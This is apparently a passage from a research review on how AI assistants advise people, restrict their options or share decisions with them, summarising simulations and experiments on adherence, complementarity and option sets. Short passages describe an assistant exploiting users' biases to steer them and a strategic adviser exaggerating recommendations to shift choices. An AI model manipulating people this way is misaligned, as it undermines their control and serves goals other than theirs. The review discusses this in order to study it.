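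| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Known reward function, fully automated | 187.6 |
| Advice | 185.5 |
| Advice and direct changes | 175.0 |
| Learn, then automate (best result) | 165.6 |
| Partial automation | 163.1 |
| Unassisted manager | 123.7 |

Advice did nearly as well as a planner that knew the reward function would. It also did significantly better than the hybrid, although the hybrid had seemed better in the day trip. The best method depends on how much effort the manager puts in. When the manager put in very little, automating immediately from the prior worked best. The hybrid led from 19 interactions until advice alone overtook it at 50, when the manager made every decision. The hybrid is therefore the better choice for a manager who can make 20 or 30 of the decisions, while advice alone is better for one who has time to make them all. The hybrid probably fell behind because the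 manager could not veto or undo its direct changes.

Much of the benefit of assistance came from better planning alone. In this experiment, partial automation never returned control to the manager, so it learned nothing about them and planned for a typical business. It still scored 39 points more than the unassisted manager, almost two thirds of the 62-point gain from advice. Because it never returned control, its score is not a fair measure of what returning control can achieve.

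Inferring the manager's bias helped here too. Assistants that assumed every manager was optimistic, unbiased or pessimistic scored 179.9, 175.5 and 173.3 respectively, which is 6 to 12 points lower than the assistant that inferred the bias. These differences are statistically significant, but much smaller than the gain from having an adviser at all.

The inventory results are less informative about tacit goals than the day-trip results are. Five numbers describe everything the assistant doesn't know about what the manager wants, and a real manager could look up some of them. The cost of losing a customer would be harder to state.

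### Does the person reject bad advice?

De Peuter and Kaski prefer advice to automation mainly because considering a suggestion takes little effort and a person who stays in control can quickly reject a bad one. This would make advice safe even when the assistant has misunderstood the goal, and their results support the claim for simulated travellers.

However, these travellers were very good at recognising bad advice. They could not describe their goal to the assistant, but they judged every change by exactly that goal. In the earlier example, adding a museum lowered the value of the trip by 0.15 for one traveller and raised it by 0.04 for another. With β₂ = 25, the middle of the range in the simulation, and a choice only between adding the museum and changing nothing, the first traveller would add it about 2% of the time and the second about 73% of the time. A real person might not notice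 that a museum makes the day slightly worse until they visit it, and someone whose goal has not yet formed has nothing definite to check a recommendation against.

The simulated people also came from the same family of user models that the assistant used for planning. The assistant did not know an individual's tastes or biases, but it knew how any given tastes and biases would affect behaviour. In practice, its model of those effects would also have to be right. The assistant tracked only a limited sample of possible tastes, so its reward model was slightly wrong, and its advice still worked. This shows some tolerance for errors about what a person wants, but De Peuter and Kaski say that their experiments did not test errors in the user model itself, such as errors about how a person responds to advice.

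*AssistanceZero* (2025) shows how much the choice of user model can matter. It trained assistants to help build structures, using eight different models of the human builder, then tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with models of a rational or noisily rational builder did worst. The result doesn't carry over exactly to advice, because these assistants acted directly, but De Peuter and Kaski's user model is also noisily rational.

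Some evidence also suggests that people don't always reject bad advice. In the sepsis treatment experiment in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI advised some participants on which options to avoid. When it wrongly advised against a good plan, the share of participants choosing the plans it had advised against fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

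De Peuter and Kaski accept that their safety argument fails for people whose biases lead them to follow bad advice. They suggest adding those biases to the user model so that the assistant can allow for them, but warn that an assistant with a very accurate user model could exploit a person's biases to weaken their control. Allowing for biases and exploiting them can be hard to tell apart. In the day-trip simulation, the hybrid began by adding sights itself, which brought more of the map within 500 metres of the route. Travellers who refused to consider distant sights then accepted more of its recommendations. This helped them because the assistant was working towards their goal. An assistant that had inferred the wrong goal, or was serving a museum's owner, could steer them in the same way.

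*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) examines advisers with objectives of their own. People often move only part of the way towards a recommendation, and an adviser that expects this can adjust its recommendation to get the final decision it wants. If a traveller plans to spend two hours in museums and usually moves halfway towards any suggestion, an adviser that wants them to spend three hours can recommend four. Even an honest adviser would have a reason to exaggerate if it were sure that three hours was best, and the traveller's caution would then protect them less.

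### When people follow advice only some of the time

The switching rule assumes that people are more likely to follow good advice than bad. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, make a less favourable assumption. In their model, a person follows each recommendation with a fixed probability q and otherwise does what they usually do:

π_eff = q · π_alg + (1 − q) · π_base

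The recommended policy is π_alg, the person's usual policy is π_base, and the policy the person actually follows is π_eff. The assistant is assumed to know the reward function, which De Peuter and Kaski do not assume.

A person who follows good advice half the time can end up worse off than with no advice, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show with a five-state example. In medical terms, a doctor normally uses an established treatment that leads to a good outcome, worth 1 per period. A new treatment leads to the same outcome with an extra benefit of 0.1, but only if the doctor chooses the right follow-up. The doctor has no experience with the new treatment and would normally choose a follow-up that leads to a bad outcome, worth −1 per period.

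A doctor who always follows the advice gets both steps right, and one who never follows it never starts the new treatment. The danger lies in following the first recommendation and ignoring the second. If each period counts half as much as the one before, the expected values are:

| Chance of following each recommendation | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 75% | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.46 |
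| 95% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.55 |

The new treatment is the best decision, but the assistant should recommend it only if the doctor follows more than 95% of recommendations. Otherwise, it should recommend the established treatment. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any q strictly between 0 and 1 and any size of loss, there is a problem in which recommending the best policy leaves the person at least that much worse off than their usual practice would.

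Following the advice only some of the time can also help if the assistant's policy has a flaw that the person's habits correct. If the doctor's usual follow-up led to an outcome worth 3 per period, following the advice half the time would give 0.78, compared with 0.50 for the doctor's usual policy and 0.55 for the assistant's. This cannot happen when the assistant's policy is already the best possible.

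To correct for this, the assistant includes the person's habits in the plan. It replaces the effect of each action with a mixture, in which the person takes the recommended action with probability q and their usual one with probability 1 − q. It then solves this new problem by standard methods. This is a special case of De Peuter and Kaski's transition formula, with a user model in which the person is equally likely to follow good and bad advice. With this correction, advice never makes the expected result worse than the person's usual practice, and a person who follows more of it never does worse than one who follows less. Both guarantees require the assistant to know the usual policy and q.

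Grand-Clément and Pauphilet used two simulations to measure how much return is lost when advice assumes perfect adherence. In one, an operator decided when to repair a machine. For an operator who waited whenever they didn't follow the advice, recommending the policy that was best under perfect adherence lost up to 13.34% of the return that adjusted advice would have achieved. It lost nothing if the operator followed at least 88% of recommendations. For an operator whose default was to repair the machine once it had broken, the largest loss was 4.01%.

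The other concerned drug doses. The largest loss was 6.52% when the usual practice was always to give a low dose, 0.97% when it was a medium dose and close to zero when it was a high dose. An assistant therefore needs to know both how often people ignore it and what they do instead.

The correction doesn't always change the advice. If each decision is separate, as with unrelated patients, ignoring advice about one patient does not affect the next. The best recommendation is then the best decision, however often the person follows it. The museum-or-park example was also a single decision, but the best recommendation was not the best booking, because the assistant did not know the traveller's goal and the chance that the traveller would follow its advice depended on that goal.

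In practice, q is uncertain. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that an assistant should plan for the lowest plausible value of q to get the best guaranteed result. A lower limit is also easier to estimate than the exact value. Records of past decisions can still be misleading, because a person who does what the assistant recommends might have done it anyway. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a more flexible model, in which the chance of each action depends on both the recommendation and the situation. For example, a driver may follow advice on acceleration much more closely on an empty road than in traffic.

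The model has a more serious limitation when goals are tacit. It plans around every departure from the advice, whatever the reason. If the doctor avoids the new treatment because patients find it distressing, and the reward function leaves this out, then the table above is wrong and the doctor's usual policy may be the best one. The assistant would keep adjusting its advice for the doctor's "unreliability" and would never learn that its reward function was incomplete. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant could learn from the refusals, provided its family of reward functions included the patients' distress.

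### When a good proposal is hard to judge

A person may also refuse advice because checking it is too much work. A programmer might reject a rewrite of a whole file, even if it would improve the program, and accept a small correction that they can check in a minute. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, extend the earlier approach to cover such cases. The person accepts or rejects each proposal, and accepts with probability

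P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ · [ΔV − ρ · g(d)]))

ΔV is the improvement the proposal would bring, and κ plays the role of β₂. The new term contains the distance d between the proposal and the present state, a function g that converts distance into difficulty, and a number ρ that measures how much this difficulty deters the person.

With κ = 2, a person accepts an improvement of 1 that needs no checking 88% of the time, the same rate as under the switching rule. If ρ = 0.5, g(d) = d² and the proposal is at distance 2, the probability drops to 12%. An assistant that used the switching rule would treat a refusal as strong evidence that the person disliked the proposal, even though they would have liked the result.

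To distinguish the two reasons for a refusal, the assistant needs to learn ρ, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the person will probably reject the proposals that reveal most about it. In their example, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5 and the improvement equals the distance. The person is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at distance 2, but the most informative proposal is at a distance of about 3, where the person would accept only about one time in six. Very small changes reveal little about ρ because checking them takes almost no effort, and very large ones reveal little because the person rejects them whatever the exact value of ρ.

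Zhu and colleagues tested a planner that looks two proposals ahead and accounts for the information it would gain from each response. In one task, the assistant had five proposals to guide a simulated user to the end of whichever of four branches the user preferred. When distant proposals were hard to judge, the planner succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs, compared with 21.5% for the best method that looked only one step ahead. A planner given the user's preferences and limits in advance succeeded in 99%. When proposals were easier to judge, the new planner had no advantage over the simpler methods.

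A smaller task with two proposals tested whether the benefit came from looking ahead or from anticipating what a response would reveal. The full planner succeeded in 81.5% of runs. A version that looked equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn succeeded in 55.5%, and a method that did not look ahead succeeded in 55.0%. Only the full planner began with a small test proposal, and it did so in every run. As in the earlier work, the simulated users responded exactly as the planner's user model assumed. In real tasks, difficulty will also depend on more than distance. For example, changing one line of a computer program can affect many other parts.

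*More Than Irrational* (2025) applies a similar idea to memory. Its assistant infers how quickly a simulated user forgets during a navigation task, and learns which kind of help to give and when. It also accounts for the downside of each intervention.

### When to stay silent

De Peuter and Kaski's assistant recommends something at every step and treats a rejected recommendation as having almost no downside, which ignores the possibility that people stop listening. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) considers experts who make their own decision before seeing any advice. Its adviser models when an expert would change their mind, and can withhold a recommendation that would not be worthwhile.

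*When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models how advice changes a person's engagement, which is the probability that they pay attention to later advice and follow it. Engagement falls when the assistant tells them something they would have got right anyway, and rises when advice prevents an error or when they make a mistake without it. In the main simulation, each piece of redundant advice reduces engagement by 30%, so a fully engaged person who receives three in a row would follow the next piece only 34% of the time.

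The simulated person was always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and the situation changed every 20 steps. Over 100 steps, they made 91% of decisions correctly when the assistant planned when to stay silent, 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it never did. The planned policy was to stay silent in familiar situations so that the person would still be listening in unfamiliar ones. In further simulations, the advantage over constant advice was often only two or three percentage points. It disappeared when the person made mistakes in familiar situations at least 20% of the time, because constant advice was then the best policy.

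Steyvers and Mayer assume that the advice is always correct and that every decision has a right answer, and they did not test their assumptions about engagement on people. Planning when to stay silent would be harder if the traveller's goal were tacit, because the assistant often cannot tell whether the traveller would have chosen well without advice.

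## How people use advice, and when it improves their decisions

An assistant that can only advise depends on the person to accept its good suggestions and reject its bad ones. De Peuter and Kaski's simulated travellers did this well because the simulation made them judge every suggestion by their true goal. Real people do it less reliably. They sometimes accept advice that makes a decision worse (*over-reliance*) or reject advice that would have made it better (*under-reliance*). A person who avoids enough of both errors can reach *complementarity* with the AI, where the pair does better than either would alone.

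Complementarity is a stricter test than whether advice helps, because it requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. Suppose a doctor alone makes the right diagnosis in 60% of cases, an AI alone in 80%, and the two together in 75%. The advice has helped the doctor, but the AI alone would have diagnosed more patients correctly.

### What the pooled experiments show

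Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that met their criteria, which included measuring how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. Many experiments tested several conditions, so there were 370 effects in all. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each effect as

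g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for small samples. Compared with people alone, the pairs did better by 0.64. Compared with whichever of the person and the AI did better alone, they did worse by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a gain of about 6 points over people alone and a loss of about 2 against the better performer.

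Results varied widely around this average. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better performer by 0.27. In creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended, pairs did better by 0.19. Only 34 effects came from creation tasks, too few to establish that this gain was real, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks let each side do what it does best, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say.

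It also mattered who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, pairs beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, pairs fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

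A person who always copied the AI would have scored 73% on the reviews. Participants scored 69%, so in every 100 reviews they must have changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With the birds, they made 17 more changes per 100 that helped than that hurt. Because copying every answer matches the AI's score, over-reliance alone cannot make a pair do worse than the AI. A pair does worse only when the person's departures from the advice do more harm than good. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are weaker at a task are also worse at judging when to trust themselves.

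These experiments mostly used older systems that classify or predict. For generative AI, the best evidence is a follow-up by the same team. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results, which gave 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Pairs did 0.53 better than people alone. Only 171 of the effects, from 54 experiments, could also be compared with the AI alone, and in those, pairs did 0.35 worse (0.18 to 0.52) than the better of the person or the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the gap shrinks to 0.20. The pattern therefore also holds for generative AI, but the intervals from the two analyses overlap too much to show that it has become stronger.

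The newer figures need some caution because AI agents did most of the work. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system checked separate samples and agreed with 83% of the decisions on whether to include a paper after reading it in full. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, so 0.53 may be too high. The analysis accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably contains few results from the newest models.

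In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation. Both findings come from comparing different experiments, so the experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

These results suggest that advice helps people do better than they would alone, but that they still do worse than a stronger adviser would. A traveller with a tacit goal may be more like the people who classified birds than those who read reviews, because the traveller probably knows more about their own taste than the assistant does. This is encouraging for designs in which the AI only gives advice, but it extrapolates from tasks that didn't involve taste.

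### Recommending a plan or commenting on one

Most advisers give the person an answer and leave them to decide whether to accept it. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue, without offering data, that this turns the person into a supervisor who has to reason backwards from the adviser's conclusion (*How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*). Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*.

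The 21 participants, most of whom had experience with this kind of investment, built a portfolio from 31 funds on a simulated trading platform. They first invested without help, then revised the portfolio twice, with a different assistant each time, in random order. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o. One recommended funds to buy or sell at the press of a button. The other asked participants to write down what they planned to do and why, then inserted comments into their text, pointing out gaps without recommending particular funds. For example, one participant was considering two biotechnology funds and planned to buy one. The assistant asked why they didn't diversify, since the funds had a different focus.

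| Measure | Assistant that recommends | Assistant that extends the person's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Average workload score (higher means more effort) | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Said it gave them new insights | 14 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Found it helpful | 15 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
| Average increase in countries covered | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident before seeing the results | 18 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
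| Satisfied after seeing the results | 9 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

Reicherts and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that extending people's reasoning led to slightly better outcomes. The increase in the number of countries varied far more between participants than between assistants, and participants spread their money across industries slightly better with the recommending assistant. Reicherts and colleagues had so few participants that they reported only descriptive statistics.

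Writing the explanation took about eight minutes, nearly all of the extra time, and some participants said in interviews that they found it hard to put their strategy into words. One "had a hard time describing why I'm doing things". The comments seemed to help most when people were still making up their minds. Those who already had a plan tended to take the comments only as confirmation or dismiss them as noise. The recommending assistant was better at suggesting ideas people hadn't considered, but some felt that its suggestions came before they had thought for themselves. Eleven participants preferred the recommending assistant and ten preferred the one that commented.

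An assistant could combine feedback with recommendations by letting the person sketch a plan, commenting on it and then offering a few alternatives. If the person cannot explain their plan, the assistant may need to start with a concrete recommendation to give them something to react to.

### Choosing when to give advice

The best kind of support may depend on the person and the question. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a system to choose among four kinds of support in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

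Participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises for them. If the person wanted to become more flexible, for instance, a set with pilates was better than one with running. The system could:

- show nothing
- show a recommendation with a reason
- show only the reason, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals"
- offer a button that revealed the recommendation and the reason.

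To collect training data, Buçinca and colleagues gave 142 people varying kinds of support, assigned largely at random. They then used *Q-learning*, a method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. The system distinguished 64 situations, according to what the question was about, whether the AI was right, how much the participant already knew, how well they had done on similar questions, and their *need for cognition*, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys thinking hard. The reward was

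r = (1 − λ) · p + λ · d

Here p is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly, and d is 1 if they answer a later question on the same subject correctly without help. Increasing λ shifts the emphasis from immediate accuracy to learning.

In the first experiment, 316 people used the system trained for accuracy, the system trained for learning, or an assistant that always gave a recommendation and a reason. The AI was right on 15 of the 21 questions with support, or 71%. Average scores were:

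| Need for cognition and type of question | Trained for accuracy | Trained for learning | Always recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, with support | 75% | 66% | 67% |
| Low, with support | 70% | 68% | 65% |
| High, later without support | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| Low, later without support | 56% | 66% | 64% |

In both groups, people using the accuracy-trained system did significantly better than those who always saw a recommendation. Participants with a high need for cognition achieved complementarity, scoring 75% with the system, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. In the low group, those who used the accuracy-trained system did worse on the later test than those who used the learning-trained one. The second experiment, with 964 people, added comparisons with random support and with reasons alone. It confirmed the benefit for accuracy but not for learning.

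Accuracy scores alone also reveal little about how people use advice. Someone who always sees a recommendation and gets 14 of 21 questions right (67%) may have followed five of the six wrong recommendations and rejected two of the fifteen right ones, or followed three of the wrong ones and rejected four of the right ones. In the first case, the person mainly needs to become more sceptical, while in the second they also need to trust good advice more.

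The best policy for accuracy was usually to show the AI's recommendation when it was right and nothing when it was wrong. The Harvard announcement describes the system as taking account of the AI's confidence, but in the experiments the system had data on whether each recommendation was correct, which a real adviser would lack. In an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. There were only two sets of exercises to choose from, so a system with that data could have recommended the right one every time. The experiments therefore show that people decide better when an assistant withholds its wrong advice, but not how much of the benefit would remain if the assistant had to estimate when it was wrong.

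Letting people ask for advice does not solve the problem either. In the training data, people with a low need for cognition rarely asked, while those with a high need were more than twice as likely to ask.

Steyvers and Mayer's simulated adviser is never wrong, and it stays silent for a different reason, to save the person's attention for when they need help. Earlier methods required a designer to set the penalty for each interruption. In Steyvers and Mayer's model, the penalty is the attention the adviser loses, some of which it can regain. For example, if a person whose chance of following advice had fallen to 34% followed it and avoided an error as a result, that chance would rise to 54%.

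When a person's goal is tacit, both the person and the adviser may lack the feedback this model relies on. The adviser infers the person's engagement partly from whether each decision was correct. The person has to recognise whether they would have decided correctly without help, but a traveller, for example, may not know whether they would have thought of visiting a gallery on their own.

### Measuring success when there is no correct answer

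Hotel reviews are either fake or genuine, and in the exercise task an expert decided in advance which set was better. The descriptions of the fictional people listed their goals and preferences, so participants had no unstated wishes to discover. The investment study also supplied the goal, which was to invest for a cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio for about ten years. Some participants chased short-term gains anyway and ignored comments about diversification. This was a mistake given the assigned goal, but it might have been what they wanted if they had been investing their own money.

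Over-reliance and under-reliance are therefore hard to measure when the goal is tacit. Suppose the participants who overrode the AI's correct answers about hotel reviews had instead been choosing hotels, and a researcher had scored the hotels on price and location. Rejecting the AI's recommendation of the highest-scoring hotel would count as under-reliance, even if the person rejected it because it looked gloomy. The same problem arose when Virginia's judges ignored the risk score for young defendants.

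The pooled averages have the same limitation. An experiment can be included in the comparison with the better performer only if it has a score for the AI alone, and that score is hard to define when only the person can say whether the result is good. The 2026 analysis also excludes studies that measured only people's experience of working with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues limit their 2024 conclusion to the aspects of performance that researchers chose to study.

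One solution is to use the person's own later judgement as the standard. People would then over-rely on advice when they accept suggestions they later wish they had rejected, and under-rely on it when they reject suggestions they later wish they had accepted. Suppose travellers accept 80 of 100 suggestions from one adviser and 60 of 100 from another. A week after their trips, they are still glad they accepted 50 of the 80 and 55 of the 60. The first adviser has the higher acceptance rate, but the second gave more suggestions that travellers are still glad they accepted. A full comparison would also include how travellers later feel about the suggestions they rejected.

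*Later regret* is the most direct measure, and the investment study measured something close to it. With the recommending assistant, 18 participants were confident in their decision, but only 9 were satisfied once they saw how the portfolio performed. With the other assistant, 14 were confident and 14 were satisfied. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the recommendations, or felt less responsible for decisions that had come from the AI. But satisfaction also depends on luck. A sensible portfolio can still lose money, and the researchers had invented the future prices. A traveller may similarly regret going to an outdoor market only because it rained. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomly assigning people to different assistants under the same conditions, and by asking whether the choice was reasonable given what the person knew at the time.

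*Revisions* are easier to record. A researcher could count how many of an assistant's additions the person removes over the following days. The care planning study recorded revisions of this kind between its scenarios. But revisions are ambiguous, because a person may change a plan if the advice was bad or if it prompted them to think further. They may also leave a plan alone because they like it or because they never looked at it again. It would help to ask for a reason with each change and to check whether people who planned without the assistant revise just as much.

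*Choices after reflection* give the person a second chance to decide, ideally when the assistant is no longer there to persuade them. A traveller could make one plan alone and then another with the assistant. A week later, they would choose between the two without being told which was which. The delay gives any temporary shift in their preferences time to fade. It also helps to ask in more than one way, because people's answers can depend on how the question is asked, as they did with the casino bets.

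Even a considered later choice is an imperfect standard. The traveller's goal may have changed during the week, so the original advice may have been right when the assistant gave it. The assistant may also have changed what the traveller wants, and a traveller who never saw a better alternative has no reason to regret missing it. Researchers could find some of these missed alternatives by adding a few options to the later choice that neither the traveller nor the assistant originally chose. For decisions that cannot wait, such as emergency treatment, researchers would have to rely on choices the person made beforehand or on what they say afterwards.

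## Restricting the options or dividing the decision

An adviser cannot stop a person from rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice. An assistant with partial control can prevent some of these mistakes, either by removing options before the person chooses or by making part of the decision itself. Both limit the harm from the person's errors but make the assistant's errors harder for the person to correct. This is riskier when the goal is tacit, because the assistant may remove an option without knowing why the person might want it.

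### Keeping the options that score well

The system in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* removes options at every step of a task. An AI agent scores the available actions, and the system rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It keeps the best action and every other action a for which

q(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε

Here q(a) is the scaled score, W is a small random boost, and ε sets how many actions stay open to the person, from usually only the AI's top-scoring action at ε = 0 to every action at ε = 1. The person has to choose from the actions that remain, which form the *option set*.

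The number of options changes from step to step. With ε = 0.1, scores of 1, 0.3 and 0 leave the person one option, while scores of 1, 0.95, 0.92 and 0 leave three. The person therefore has the most choice when the AI's scores for the leading options are close.

The random boost makes ε easier to tune. Without it, an action that scores 0.8 would be available at ε = 0.20 but not at ε = 0.19, so the results could jump between two nearly identical settings. With the amount of randomness in the researchers' experiment, the action is available about 32% of the time at 0.19 and 5% at 0.18. The researchers prove that the boost makes the average reward change smoothly with ε, so a trial at one value also gives some information about nearby values.

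Their search method uses this smoothness. It splits the range of ε, from 0 to 1, into two halves and has people do the task with ε set to the midpoint of each. It discards any interval whose average result is clearly below the best, splits the remaining intervals in half, and tests the new midpoints with more trials. Since ε can also be 0 or 1, a well-tuned system should do at least about as well on average as either the AI or the person alone.

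### The wildfire game

The researchers tested the system with 1,600 people recruited online, who played 16,000 games in all. Each game showed a forest of 100 tiles, some on fire. On every turn the player put out one burning tile, and the remaining fires could then spread to neighbouring tiles, more easily to those with more trees. The score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end. The system faded out the burning tiles that players were not allowed to choose.

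The AI had practised on 150,000 simulated games and played much better than people did on their own. People did best with ε between 0.08 and 0.12, when their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people who could choose any burning tile and 2.31% higher than the AI's. The reward subtracts a point for each tile that catches fire, so the 29.65% increase presumably means that the fires destroyed about 30% fewer tiles.

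The lead over the AI is small but statistically significant. The researchers picked the best range of ε using the same games they used for the comparison, which may make the lead look slightly larger than it is. They also tested only one simple game and used the same ε at every point in it.

This result is still unusual, because in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, pairs of a person and an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Players in the wildfire game only had to choose well among tiles that the AI already rated highly, and did not have to judge when to trust it.

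Players in the experiment knew that they had to save as many tiles as possible, and the researchers trained the AI to do the same, so the experiment does not test tacit goals. The researchers' model does allow for private information, such as what a doctor learns by talking to a patient. The game shows that people and an AI can combine their skill and information when they agree on the goal, but it does not show what happens when the AI's scores leave out something the person wants.

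### When the scores leave something out

Suppose a traveller has one free hour and four places to spend it. The assistant scores them by popularity, but the traveller most enjoys watching people make things.

| Place | Assistant's score | Value to the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | 1 | 4 |
| Market | 0.8 | 7 |
| Potter's workshop | 0.5 | 9 |
| Wax museum | 0 | 1 |

The traveller would recognise the workshop as the best choice if they thought about it properly, but a longer list makes this harder. Assume that they pick the best available option with probability 1, 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5 from a set of one, two, three or four, and otherwise pick evenly among the rest. Ignoring the random boost, the results are:

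| ε | Options left | Chance of picking the best of them | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Cathedral | 100% | 4.00 |
| From 0.2 to just below 0.5 | Cathedral, market | 90% | 6.70 |
| From 0.5 to just below 1 | Cathedral, market, workshop | 70% | 7.95 |
| 1 | All four | 50% | 6.50 |

With three options, for example, the traveller gets 9 with probability 0.7 and an average of 5.5 otherwise, for an overall average of 7.95. Restricting the options helps here even though the assistant has misunderstood the goal, because its scores are good enough to rule out the wax museum.

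In the set of two, the assistant has excluded the best option, the workshop, so the traveller could not get more than 7 even if they never made a mistake. The expected value of 6.70 is still slightly higher than the 6.50 they would get with all four places. With all four, the traveller would choose the workshop half the time, and on each of those occasions the restriction makes them worse off by at least 2. It makes up for this by preventing bad choices on other occasions.

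A traveller who chooses more carefully would do better choosing from the full list than from the set of two. If they picked the workshop from the full list 60% of the time instead of 50%, their expected value would rise to 7.00.

The best ε also depends on whom the designer tunes it for. Suppose two thirds of travellers share the assistant's ranking and value the four places at 9, 7, 4 and 1, while the other third have the values in the table. All of them choose equally reliably. The average is 8.10 with two options and 7.95 with three, so a designer who tunes ε for the best average would offer two. Travellers who love workshops would then never see a workshop on the list, and would get 6.70 instead of the 7.95 they would get with three options. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* suggests varying ε with the situation, but in this example it would need to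 vary with the person as well.

Tuning the size of the set is a problem when the goal is tacit. The wildfire game reported a score after every game, but a traveller would have to report how good each choice was. If the assistant asked whether they had picked the best place on the list, they would say yes 100%, 90%, 70% and 50% of the time for sets of one, two, three and four. The assistant would then choose sets of one, which are the worst for the traveller. Asking how much they enjoyed the visit would be better, although a traveller who has never seen a potter's workshop may rate the market very highly.

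The search also needs many trials. The researchers ran it after the experiment by drawing repeatedly on the recorded games, and the run they show in detail had a budget of 30,000 games. A single traveller won't plan thousands of trips, so in practice the designer would have to tune ε on other people's choices.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) presents a method that needs fewer trials for tasks with a right answer, such as labelling a picture. The method assumes that a person who finds the right answer in a large set would also find it in any smaller set that still contains it, so one response shows what would have happened at many other settings. The same assumption is plausible for a traveller who picks the workshop from a list of three, but the choice would not show the assistant whether the workshop was right for the traveller.

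### Should the person be able to leave the list?

The evidence from labelling tasks is against letting the traveller choose something that isn't on the list. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) cites a large experiment that compared people who had to choose from the AI's list with people who could also choose outside it. The second group did worse overall. They gave a wrong answer when the list contained the right one more often than they found the right answer when the list omitted it.

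These tasks have correct answers that an AI can learn from past examples, so a person who rejects the AI's whole list is often wrong to do so. The result may not hold when the goal is tacit, because the person is then probably the better judge of whether something important is missing. A forced choice can also hide a tacit constraint, as it did for the Novartis chemists who had to choose between two unacceptable molecules.

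The benefit of letting a person ask for more options depends on how many the assistant then shows. Suppose the assistant offers the cathedral and the market, and the traveller asks for more. Adding only the next-best option, the workshop, raises the expected value from 6.70 to 7.95. Showing the full list lowers it to 6.50, because the traveller is more likely to make a mistake. Lengthening the list gradually therefore seems better than showing it all at once.

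The example assumes that people choose better than at random. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also considers a decision maker who treats every option on the list as equally likely to be right and picks one at random. For such a traveller, lists of one, two, three and four options would be worth 4.00, 5.50, 6.67 and 5.25 on average. The list of three is still best, but its benefit now comes entirely from removing the wax museum, because the traveller uses no judgement in choosing.

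### Counting the good choices a list prevents

A designer may accept that a system makes some decisions worse in return for a better average, but should know how often this happens. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) says that a system causes *counterfactual harm* when a person who would have been right alone would be wrong with the system. The paper shows how to estimate this harm before anyone uses the system.

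The method needs only a record of decisions that people made without help. For each decision, the designer works out which list the system would have shown. If removing wrong answers never makes a person miss a right answer they would otherwise have found, the harm is the share of cases where the person was right but the list would have left out their answer.

Suppose people were right in 70 of 100 cases, and the system would have excluded the right answer in 4 of those 70. The estimated harm is then 4% of all cases. But no experiment can confirm the assumption behind this estimate, because nobody can make the same decision both with and without the list under identical conditions.

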